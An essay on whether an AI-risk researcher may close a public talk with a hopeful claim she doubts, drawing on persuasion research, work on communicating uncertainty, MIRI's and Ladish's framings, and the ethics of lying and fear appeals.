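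In an experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, students could collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half planned how to collect it, and the others planned how to spend it. Of those who planned how to collect it, 80% did so, compared with 50% of the others. The first group also recognised words such as "corridor" faster, which suggests that the plan had made them more alert to the route.

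Suppose 20 of every 100 people at the researcher's talk leave intending to write a letter, and half of them do, producing ten letters. If making a plan led 80% of them to follow through, there would be 16. To get 16 letters without plans, she would have to persuade 32 people to intend to write. Political letters take more effort than coupons, so the real benefit would probably be smaller, but she can ask people to make a plan without exaggerating anything.

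### Small effects and conditional claims

Charity collectors sometimes say that even a penny will help. O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compared 30 choices that people make when they write persuasive messages, and this was one of the more effective. Their results are correlations, which convert to *d* as follows:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

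The table gives some of their results in this form. The two rows about objections come from *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), which uses meta-analyses by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe to examine whether arguing well conflicts with persuading people.

| What the message does | Studies | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more evidence | 31 | 0.46 |
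| Says that even a small contribution helps | 34 | 0.46 |
| Presents the action as highly effective, compared with less effective | 24 | 0.40 |
| Spells out its arguments | 18 | 0.28 |
| Recommends something specific | 18 | 0.20 |
| Raises an objection and answers it, compared with ignoring it | 42 | 0.16 |
| Names its sources | 13 | 0.14 |
| Raises an objection without answering it, compared with ignoring it | 65 | −0.10 |

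Telling people that a small contribution helps had about as large an effect as telling them that an action is highly effective. But these effects were measured in different experiments, so they don't show that a modest claim about letters would work as well as a bold one. A penny adds to a charity's total whatever anyone else does, whereas a letter may change nothing. The researcher should therefore name a small effect she believes in, such as showing a representative that voters care.

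She can describe a large effect by making a conditional claim. She thinks a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 40%, so she can honestly say it would make people much safer if governments agreed to it. Some listeners may hear this as a prediction that governments will agree, so she should also say how likely she thinks that is. Others will object that governments would cheat, and describing inspections she believes would work would probably be more persuasive than ignoring the objection.

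She can't rebut the objection that the campaign will probably fail, because she agrees with it. O'Keefe's results suggest that simply admitting this would lose her some support. But she can answer people who may conclude that there's no point in trying. She can say with complete conviction that a five-point reduction in the risk that everyone dies is worth a great deal.

*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* also describes experiments in which the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones grew as people thought more carefully about the message. People at a talk about AI may well think hard about what they hear. "We can fix this if you act" contains no argument for them to examine, though a speaker could supply one earlier in the talk.

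### Stating the odds

The researcher might worry that numbers such as "one in four" would make her sound unsure of herself. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on how people react when a source admits uncertainty.

In the first experiment, some people read only that about 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the first four experiments, which covered subjects from tigers to migration, the effects on trust were:

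| How the source expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range made people slightly less confident in the number, as it should, but hardly affected their trust in the source. Vague statements reduced both confidence and trust more than a range did. The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website about the unemployment rate. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw only 3.9%.

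A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that vague statements reduced trust in the information more than ranges did. It advises against replacing a known range with a phrase like "there is some uncertainty around this figure". This is a reason for the researcher to say "one in four" rather than "nobody knows whether this will work".

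AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported these findings in *Paper Summary* and concluded that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That may be too optimistic for estimates of AI risk. Van der Bles and colleagues tested uncertainty about past and present facts, which someone could in principle have measured exactly, and they note that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. Their experiments also measured trust rather than action, and a listener could trust the researcher completely but decide from her numbers that writing isn't worth the trouble.

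How she expresses the numbers may affect that decision. She can say that a very large campaign would lower the risk from 60% to 55%, or that it would have one chance in 20 of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Both statements are true on her estimates, but the second sounds more encouraging. It could mislead people who didn't know how bad the odds would remain, so she should give it along with the 60%. She should also say that one in 20 is the chance for the whole campaign, and that the chance for a single letter is far smaller.

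### Borrowed hope and admitted doubt

If the researcher can't offer much hope of her own, she can report someone else's. For example, she can summarise Wiblin's reasons without endorsing his conclusion, but she has to say that she disagrees. If she quotes only Wiblin, the audience will assume she shares his view, and she will have made the unsupported claim indirectly.

Naming a source makes messages slightly more persuasive on average, although the experiments mostly used sources that people would respect. Open disagreement is riskier. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that audiences often react badly to it. In one study it describes, people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. The researcher may therefore do better to explain where she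 and Wiblin differ. If she agrees that a determined government could stop the race and doubts only that governments will become determined, the audience will hear about a disagreement over politics instead of a general dispute between experts.

Gretton and Mastroianni are more reassuring about speakers who express their own doubts. In one experiment, students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientists who had done the research pointed out its limitations, students trusted them more and thought them no less expert. When researchers repeated the experiment in shopping malls, pointing out limitations neither helped nor hurt the scientists' credibility.

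Expressing strong doubt can still do harm. In another study, people had less trust in a scientist who called a finding about long COVID "of limited significance". That comment makes the finding sound hardly worth reporting, and "We'll probably fail" might make a letter sound hardly worth writing, so the researcher should follow her doubt immediately with a reason to act.

Some people do act on reasons of this kind. In *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, people in Poland talked about how they cope with climate change. They wanted hope, partly so that they could stay involved, but disapproved of naive faith in technology. One put the chances at "still 50-50" even if governments met their targets. They were most hopeful when talking about protesters, whose dedication they found authentic and inspiring, whereas climate summits struck them as empty shows. They might be more inspired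 by a speaker who admitted her doubts and had written her own letter than by one who promised success.

*A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* distinguishes climate scientists' "wishful hope" from hope based on specific improvements they had noticed. The second kind had declined among scientists who described their feelings again some years later. A speaker who relies on specific good news will need to keep finding more of it.

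### How pessimists ask for help

People who are much more pessimistic than the researcher already ask the public for help with AI. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but he seriously thought that humanity was very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody had a workable plan.

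He advised people to keep working anyway, and to measure their success by how much they improved humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, then:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The researcher's campaign would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 45%, a gain of 0.3 on this scale. Someone who thinks humanity has only a 1% chance would make the same gain by raising it to about 1.2%. A very pessimistic person can therefore feel that an effort has achieved something, although going from 1% to 1.2% would save far fewer lives on average than going from 40% to 45%.

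As *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains, people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some actions would help more than others. The colleague would respond by making people more confident, whereas Yudkowsky gave them a goal they could make progress towards without trying to raise their confidence. He also worried that wishful thinkers, who assume a convenient miracle will save them, stop paying attention to the real situation and so can't take advantage of any good luck that does come.

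Jeffrey Ladish objected to this approach in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was probably doomed and that people should try to improve the odds. But he found talk of dying with dignity "demotivating and depressing" and thought it would make him less effective. He acknowledged that others might react differently. In card games, a player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. Someone who plays to her outs assumes one of them will come up and chooses the moves that would win if it does.

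Ladish's version is hopeful framing because it emphasises the prospect of winning, but it doesn't require a more optimistic forecast than Yudkowsky's. The researcher could sincerely tell her audience that an enforceable treaty is one of humanity's outs. No experiment has compared the two framings, so we don't know which would lead more people to act, or whether the answer depends on the person.

MIRI candidly told its supporters in 2020 that a research effort it had begun three years earlier had largely failed, and it later moved most of its attention from technical research to communication and policy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The title is very frightening, but because it is conditional, it also implies that people could avoid dying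 this way by not building superintelligent AI.

MIRI took the same approach when asking for money. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI representative said he couldn't offer analogies to help outsiders judge its future projects, because they would be unlike anything it had tried. He instead made a modest efficacy statement and pointed to the book as evidence, suggesting that people could use it to judge "at least a little bit" MIRI's ability to succeed at new things.

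The difference in tone continued into 2026, when Coxon gave a warning and Wiblin offered encouragement. *Defeatism as disempowerment* objects that hopeless language weakens public pressure. A speaker can take this objection seriously without becoming more optimistic than the evidence allows. Defeatism is the belief that action is pointless, which the researcher doesn't hold.

### A closing line she can believe

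The researcher could replace "We can fix this if you act" with something like this:

> "Even with a very large campaign, we'll probably fail to prevent this. But a treaty would make us much safer, and I think a campaign that size would have about a one-in-four chance of winning one. No single letter will decide it. I've written mine anyway, because it took ten minutes and everyone I love is at stake. There's one on your chair. Finish it at breakfast tomorrow and post it on your way out."

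Each claim matches what she believes. She puts the risk at 55% even with a campaign, so "probably" is accurate. A treaty would reduce the risk by a third, which justifies "much safer". She can say she has written a letter and that there's one on every chair only if both are true. The last sentence gives people a plan, and since it's a request, it can't be false.

This ending is much longer than the colleague's, and people may not remember it as well. If she wants a single line, she could say, "We may fail, but a treaty would make us safer, so help us win one." "May fail" is weaker than "will probably fail", so this version is candid only if she has already told the audience her estimate.

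She should change the ending if her reasons for doubt are different. Someone who expects governments to sign a treaty but thinks it would hardly reduce the risk couldn't truthfully say "much safer". Someone who thinks letters have no influence should look for an action she does believe in instead of asking for letters.

### What might she lose?

Premise 4 is false if it means that only an unsupported claim can motivate people. The tetanus plan worked without exaggeration, and so did many of the techniques in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. But the colleague could make the weaker claim that the bold ending would motivate *more* people than the honest one, and this may be true.

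A defender of hopeful framing could point out that a bold speaker can use most of the same techniques as a doubtful one. She can leave letters on chairs, ask people to make a plan, present evidence and answer objections, and then say "We can fix this if you act". If these techniques help both speakers equally, she keeps whatever advantage her promise gives her. The one thing she can't easily add is an admission that the campaign will probably fail, which could lose the doubtful speaker support or earn him some trust.

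O'Keefe and Hoeken's results suggest roughly how large the bold speaker's advantage might be. Presenting an action as highly effective instead of less effective had an effect of *d* = 0.40. The researcher's honest ending falls between those two, so suppose the bold ending has an advantage of 0.2 over it. If 16 of every 100 people would write after hearing the honest ending, about 21 would write after the bold one. The difference could easily be smaller, because efficacy statements have barely changed people's beliefs about political action on climate change.

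For each of 30 choices about message design, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall. For presenting an action as highly effective, the interval runs from a *d* of about −0.3 to about 1.2. The interval included both positive and negative values for 28 of the 30 choices, so a technique that usually helps may do nothing or do harm with a particular audience. One of the two exceptions was giving more evidence, which an honest speaker can do freely.

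All of these figures come from other subjects, and nobody has measured how much less persuasive a speaker on AI would be if she were honest. The researcher can't measure this herself without making the promise. But she could compare truthful endings, such as giving some audiences the odds and others only the conditional claim, and count the letters. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 16 and 20 letters per 100 people, she would need more than 1,400 listeners for each ending.

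## Would persuasive success justify a claim the speaker doubts?

Suppose the colleague is right that bleak warnings about AI fail, that adding efficacy statements makes them work, and that "We can fix this if you act" produces more letters than anything the researcher could truthfully say. That would establish premises 1 to 4, but he would still have to defend premise 5, that the gain outweighs both the wrong of saying what one doubts and any resulting harm.

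People who study risk communication often don't address this question. In *Wages of Fear*, McQueen (2018) objects that debates about climate messages tend to focus narrowly on whether the messages work, and turns to Aristotle for an account of persuasion that includes its ethics and politics.

### Lies and wishful speaking

A lie is an assertion the speaker believes is false. Whether the colleague's line would be a lie depends on what the researcher means by it. If "can" means only that success is possible, she believes it, because she thinks a very large campaign has some chance of preventing a catastrophe. If she means that success is likely once people act, she believes it is false, because she puts the risk at 55% even after such a campaign.

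Suppose another speaker has never worked out whether letters influence governments. He says firmly, "We can fix this if you act," because it energises the audience. He isn't lying about letters, because he has no view of them. But by sounding confident, he misleads people into thinking he has grounds for the claim, when he has none.

In *Scientific deceit* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John calls a version of this "wishful speaking". A scientist speaks wishfully if her claim falls short of her field's standards of evidence and she makes it because of the benefits of people believing it, whether or not it is true. His example is an epidemiologist who says a vaccine is safe before the evidence is good enough, because she wants parents to keep vaccinating their children.

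On John's account, a scientist's private beliefs don't settle whether she has spoken properly. A creationist geologist does nothing wrong by reporting the accepted age of a rock, and a climate scientist who expects worse warming than the published evidence supports shouldn't say so as a scientist. John thinks wishful speaking by scientists is worse than a used-car salesman's patter, because people defer to scientists on the understanding that they follow these rules.

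This is harder to apply to the researcher's closing line. She is an expert on AI, not on legislatures, and no field has agreed how much evidence it takes to establish that letters will win a treaty. Neither fact gives her more freedom to make the claim, because it is still not established and her listeners may not notice that it falls outside her expertise.

The researcher could also mislead people using only true statements. In one of John's examples, an epidemiologist says that two studies found no side effects and that no known mechanism would cause any, but never mentions the animal studies that did find side effects. Similarly, the researcher could say that politicians' staff read letters, that countries have signed arms treaties before and that most voters want safety standards for AI, but leave out her one-in-four estimate. Some philosophers consider misleading people less serious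 than lying, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself. John rejects this defence for scientists because most listeners can't tell what has been left out.

Looking for convenient evidence would not help either. John describes an epidemiologist who picks laboratory animals that rarely show side effects so that she can later call the vaccine safe without breaking any rule. A campaign group could do the same by asking only sympathetic legislators whether letters influence them.

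### The case for permission

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a "noble lie" for the citizens of an ideal city. They will hear that they all grew inside the earth, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The story is meant to make them care more for the city and accept their places in it. Elsewhere, Socrates compares falsehood to a drug that only doctors should handle, meaning that rulers may lie for the city's benefit but other people may not.

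Many real doctors once took a similar view. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and some felt that treatment was futile. The colleague's advice began as a similar guess about how people take bad news, but it is no longer a guess if premises 1 to 4 hold.

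A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can give him a better argument than Plato's. By the researcher's own figures, each letter in a campaign of a million saves 400 lives on average. If the bold ending produces five more letters per 100 listeners than the honest one, a talk to 100 people saves another 2,000 lives on average. Most people would lie to save one life, let alone 2,000, though Kant notoriously refused to permit a lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. The listeners are also among the people the exaggeration might save.

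John also argues, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, also from 2018, that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023) sets out his reasoning in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*. A layperson who learns from a scientific body assumes that the body makes a claim because the claim meets scientific standards, and that she should accept claims that meet those standards. Neither assumption is about what the spokesperson privately thinks, so a member of a climate panel can properly announce its conclusion even if she disagrees with it.

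John argues against transparency because most people have a false picture of how science works, so seeing how it really works can make them distrust good research. In 2009 someone published emails in which climate scientists discussed keeping papers out of a report and using a "trick" to present data. Many people took the emails as proof of misconduct, but according to Moore they showed nothing like fraud.

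Arguing against honesty, John points out that policymakers may do nothing if a scientist gives them a wide range, but act if she gives them a single figure that is more precise than her evidence allows. He calls giving the single figure "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading, because it brings people to beliefs that the evidence supports. The economist Dani Rodrik described a similar practice in his own field. He told an interviewer that economists debate the drawbacks of trade agreements in seminars but leave them out in public, to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

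John offers the most sophisticated defence of less-than-honest communication by experts, but it doesn't justify the colleague's line. He proposes replacing the duty of honesty with a ban on wishful speaking, and a researcher who promises success in order to get letters written is speaking wishfully. Nor is her promise well-leading, which means using a not quite honest route to bring people to a conclusion that experts have established. No experts have established that letters will prevent an AI catastrophe. If a respected panel had, John would let her announce the finding even if she doubted it.

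It is also unclear how he can permit the falsely precise figure but forbid wishful speaking, since the evidence doesn't support the figure either.

Others think he allows too much dishonesty. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects the view that experts may lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust. Moore argues that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker. Figdor observes that scientific bodies now compete with companies, campaigners and news outlets to be believed, and argues that sincerity, transparency and honesty matter most for institutions that can't count on the public to favor them over those competitors. People who warn about AI are in that position, because AI companies have much larger audiences and can offer a more cheerful story.

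### The listener's own judgement

In *Scientific deceit*, John gives a broadly Kantian explanation of why deception is wrong, which is that a deceiver treats other people's beliefs as a mere means to her ends. Suppose a nurse in the researcher's audience has one free evening a week, which she could spend writing letters, visiting her father or volunteering for a campaign. If the researcher exaggerates what letters achieve, the nurse still makes the choice, but the researcher has misled her about one of the options.

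The colleague could reply that the nurse wants humanity to survive, so the exaggeration serves her own goals. People sometimes welcome this kind of help. A smoker who is trying to quit may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes and lie about where they are. But the smoker asked to be lied to, whereas the nurse came to find out what an expert thinks.

This argument establishes a strong presumption against deceiving the nurse but doesn't absolutely forbid it. John offers the Kantian view as a starting point, admits that it may not fully explain what is wrong with deceit, and leaves open whether some scientific deceit is permissible all things considered.

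Sissela Bok's 1978 book *Lying* proposes a test for the exceptions. Someone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative. If there is none, she should ask whether she could defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including those she means to deceive. Consulting only her conscience or a few like-minded friends isn't enough, because liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the harm, and their friends may share the bias. By this standard, the researcher and her colleague can't justify the claim just by going over the draft together.

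To defend this publicly, she would have to say something like "I'm going to tell you we can fix this, because fewer of you will write if I tell you what I think." Nobody would then believe her closing line. Moore makes the same point about well-leading, which cannot work on an audience that knows about it.

That alone doesn't mean the line fails Bok's test. The police can't tell drivers which cars are unmarked patrol cars, but they can publicly defend using them. The fairer test is whether AI researchers could publicly defend a general practice of overstating the public's power to prevent a catastrophe. Some reasonable people might accept it, given what is at stake. But unmarked patrol cars slow traffic even when drivers know about them, whereas hopeful exaggeration works only while people don't know about it. Once they knew, they would discount every hopeful claim about AI, including sincere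 ones like Wiblin's, and a speaker with real good news would have no way to convey it.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

In 1989, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine about a similar conflict. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster, which requires publicity, so they "have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts". He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest".

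Critics took this as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newspaper, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said it, and the newspaper gave him space to reply. He pointed out that critics usually left out his next sentence, "I hope that means being both." He wrote that he had been complaining about soundbite journalism, which gives nobody time to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means.

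Someone who read the interview without its last sentence could reasonably have taken it as advice to hide doubts, since Schneider said "we have to". Even on that reading, Schneider was talking about leaving caveats out of a warning, whereas the colleague wants the researcher to add a reassurance that she doubts.

Schneider proposed two solutions. One was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The researcher might say, "A treaty is like a seat belt, and we have about a one-in-four chance of getting it fitted before a likely crash." The other was to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. This works if the short version summarizes the long one. If the researcher told an audience "We can fix this" but published an article putting the risk at 55% even after a huge campaign, a curious listener would discover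 that she hadn't meant it.

Schneider also urged scientists to separate "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do", which is a choice about values, and to say which of their probabilities are subjective. The researcher's estimate of one in four is subjective, and she should tell people so. The colleague's line goes against Schneider's advice by combining a forecast with a call to action.

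### Five thousand extra letters

The consequentialist argument also has a problem on its own terms. Suppose that 100,000 people hear the bold ending and that 5,000 more of them write than would have written after the honest one. How much good those letters do depends on whether letters work, which the ending does not change:

benefit = extra letters × true effect of each letter

The table applies this to four speakers. All think a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 40%, but they disagree about whether a campaign of a million letters would win one. As before, each letter contributes equally and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

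| Chance that the campaign wins a treaty | Fall in risk from the whole campaign | Fall in risk from 5,000 letters | Lives saved by 5,000 letters, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 points | 0.09 points | 7.2 million |
| 25% (the researcher) | 5 points | 0.025 points | 2 million |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.001 points | 80,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The speaker in the first row has the most to gain from persuading people, but she can say nearly everything the colleague wants without exaggerating. Speakers further down have to exaggerate more and can expect to gain less. The speaker in the last row would deceive 100,000 people and gain nothing.

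Some of the downsides don't shrink in the same way. At ten minutes each, 5,000 letters take about 830 hours to write whether or not they work. If the audience later learns that the speaker doubted her claim, the loss of trust described earlier could extend to her warnings about the danger, which are important regardless of her opinion of letters.

A defender of the claim can reply, first, that even tiny chances matter when the stakes are this large. In the third row, the campaign has only a 1% chance of winning a treaty, but the extra letters save 80,000 lives on average.

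This is a good reason to want people to write, and the speaker can truthfully tell them, "There's probably only a 1% chance that this campaign succeeds, but so many lives are at stake that each letter saves 16 people on average." She should add that this is an average, and that almost every letter will save nobody. Some of the 5,000 might write after hearing that. The only people who would write because of the bold claim are those who would have heard her best reason and still said no. They may be bad at thinking about small probabilities, or they may have decided that their evening is better spent on something surer. Either way, by making the bold claim, the speaker would be overruling a decision they would have made knowing the facts.

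Deception also carries a small chance of increasing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that exposure would damage AI warnings in general enough to raise that risk by one percentage point. For the researcher, a 2.5% chance of exposure would cancel the benefit of 5,000 letters. For the speaker in the third row, a chance of one in 1,000 would be enough. Nobody can estimate these chances and effects precisely enough to know whether the expected benefit or the expected harm is larger, so an argument from vast stakes and tiny chances doesn't clearly favour deception.

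The other reply is that the claim could come true if enough people believed it. A government might ignore a million letters but give in to ten million, and people might write only if they expect millions of others to do the same.

This argument could be right about some campaigns, but it applies only to doubts about whether enough people will take part, and the researcher's estimate already assumes that a great many will. Believing in a weak treaty won't make it stronger. Where participation is the obstacle, she can say so: "If ten million of us write, I think we'll win. We're nowhere near that yet." That statement is true and gives people the same reason to join as the bold claim.

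### The ethics of fear and of efficacy

Health campaigners have argued about the ethics of fear appeals for decades, but mainly about the harm that fear does. In *Fear appeals in social marketing*, Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004) worry about chronic anxiety among the people most at risk, complacency among those a campaign doesn't target, and inequality, because the people who respond to frightening campaigns tend to be better off. They also criticize laboratory studies for relying too heavily on students and forcing participants to look at the message. Anyone who justifies a deception by its results would rely largely on such studies.

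Bayer and Fairchild's *Means, ends and the ethics of fear-based public health campaigns* (2016) describes how advocacy groups almost uniformly opposed the use of fear during the HIV/AIDS epidemic because they thought it was stigmatising and bound to backfire. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, summarises the wider dispute as one between bioethicists who put individual autonomy first and public health ethicists who give more weight to saving lives. Clinical Correlations' *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns* describes the view of some of these bioethicists that causing anxiety and distress is wrong whatever society gains from it. Bayer and Fairchild side with the public health ethicists and conclude that it is acceptable for campaigns to make people feel a health risk as well as know about it.

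Members of this second camp defend frightening people with the truth. They are willing to override people's comfort for the sake of results, but that doesn't support the researcher's colleague, who might expect it to. Chapman (2018), in *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, argues that pain, disfigurement and isolation really are as bad as the campaigns suggest, and that people who haven't lived with them don't appreciate this. That argument would justify the researcher's bleak description of an AI catastrophe, provided it is accurate, but would not justify overstating the remedy.

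Some chiropractors warn patients about "subluxations", supposed faults in the spine, and recommend a remedy that has no evidence behind it. Simpson calls this a fallacious appeal to fear and contrasts it with warnings about smoking, where the danger is real and quitting reduces it. The researcher's case is between the two. She thinks letters help a little, so the bold ending would exaggerate their effect but would not be baseless.

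Even a truthful campaign can look manipulative. Fairchild and Bayer (2021) argued in *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* that people might dismiss fear-based messages about COVID-19 as political manipulation even if the messages were ethically warranted. They recommended communicating the science consistently and credibly.

The researchers who ran the experiments behind premise 2 also had to decide what to tell people about remedies. Many of their efficacy statements were true, such as one Bigsby and Albarracín quote, that a vaccine is the most effective protection against tetanus. But the statements can't all have been true. Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues told some participants that breast self-examination was difficult and less effective at detecting cancer, and gave others a more favourable account of the same procedure. Maddux and Rogers, as described earlier,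 gave smokers bogus essays about the benefits of quitting.

Bigsby and Albarracín did not report which efficacy statements were false or what experimenters told participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception in research only if the study has significant value and an honest method isn't feasible. It also requires researchers to explain the deception to participants, ideally as soon as they finish. The first rule resembles premises 4 and 5. The researcher could not follow the second, because if she told her audience at the door that she hadn't meant the closing line, few of them would post their letters. Unlike research participants, her listeners also haven't agreed to take part in a study.

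According to Bigsby and Albarracín, few studies try to lower people's sense of efficacy, probably because doing so "is considered unethical", a view they take from Popova's 2012 review. The worry is presumably that someone who reads that self-examination doesn't work will stop checking for lumps. If that makes it wrong to lower people's confidence, is it also wrong to inflate it?

Raising people's confidence in a protective measure can also harm them. A woman who has too much faith in self-examination may skip a mammogram. A trial of about 266,000 women in Shanghai, published in 2002, found that teaching self-examination did not reduce deaths from breast cancer, so telling women that it would protect them may have been more misleading than telling them it wouldn't. Lowering confidence is sometimes right. Doctors should tell patients that condoms don't always prevent HIV, even though this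 makes patients less confident in condoms. A statement's truth and its effect on what people do seem to matter more than its effect on their confidence.

The researcher's exaggeration is likely to do less harm than a false attack on a tetanus vaccine, because people who believe the attack could die, while misplaced faith in letters may waste only ten minutes. But the researcher would be interfering with her listeners' judgement just as much.

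### When could a defender still claim permission?

Rocks keep a lifeguard's boat from reaching an exhausted swimmer. He shouts, "You're nearly there, keep going!" although she has a long way to swim and he doubts she'll make it. Hardly anyone would blame him. Bok also thought lies could be justified in a sudden crisis, when a life is at stake and there is no time to find another way, but she was warier of extending this to dangers that last for years.

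The table compares the features that excuse the lifeguard with the researcher's situation.

| What excuses the exaggeration | The swimmer | The researcher's audience |
|---|---|---|
| The action is the best one open to the listener | Yes, she can only swim | Doubtful, as other kinds of campaigning may do more |
| The truth would work much worse | Probably | Unknown, because nobody has compared the endings |
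| It will all be over before trust matters | Yes, within minutes | Probably not, since a treaty could take years |
| The listener would approve if she knew | Almost certainly | Some would, but others would feel used |

Premise 4 would settle only the second row, which this section has assumed favours the colleague. The other rows would still count against him. Confidence may also help the swimmer directly, by giving her the strength for another hundred strokes, whereas a listener's confidence does not make her letter more persuasive.

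AI risk could come closer to the swimmer's case. Suppose a legislature were voting tomorrow on whether to join a treaty, and the vote was so close that a few thousand messages tonight might decide it. People would have one obvious thing to do, and there would be no later round in which to lose their trust. If the researcher doubted that the treaty would be enough but thought it much better than nothing, a defender could argue that she should sound more certain than she felt on the evening news. But she would have less need than usual to exaggerate, because she could truthfully say that the vote was tomorrow, that it was close, and that a message sent tonight might change the result.
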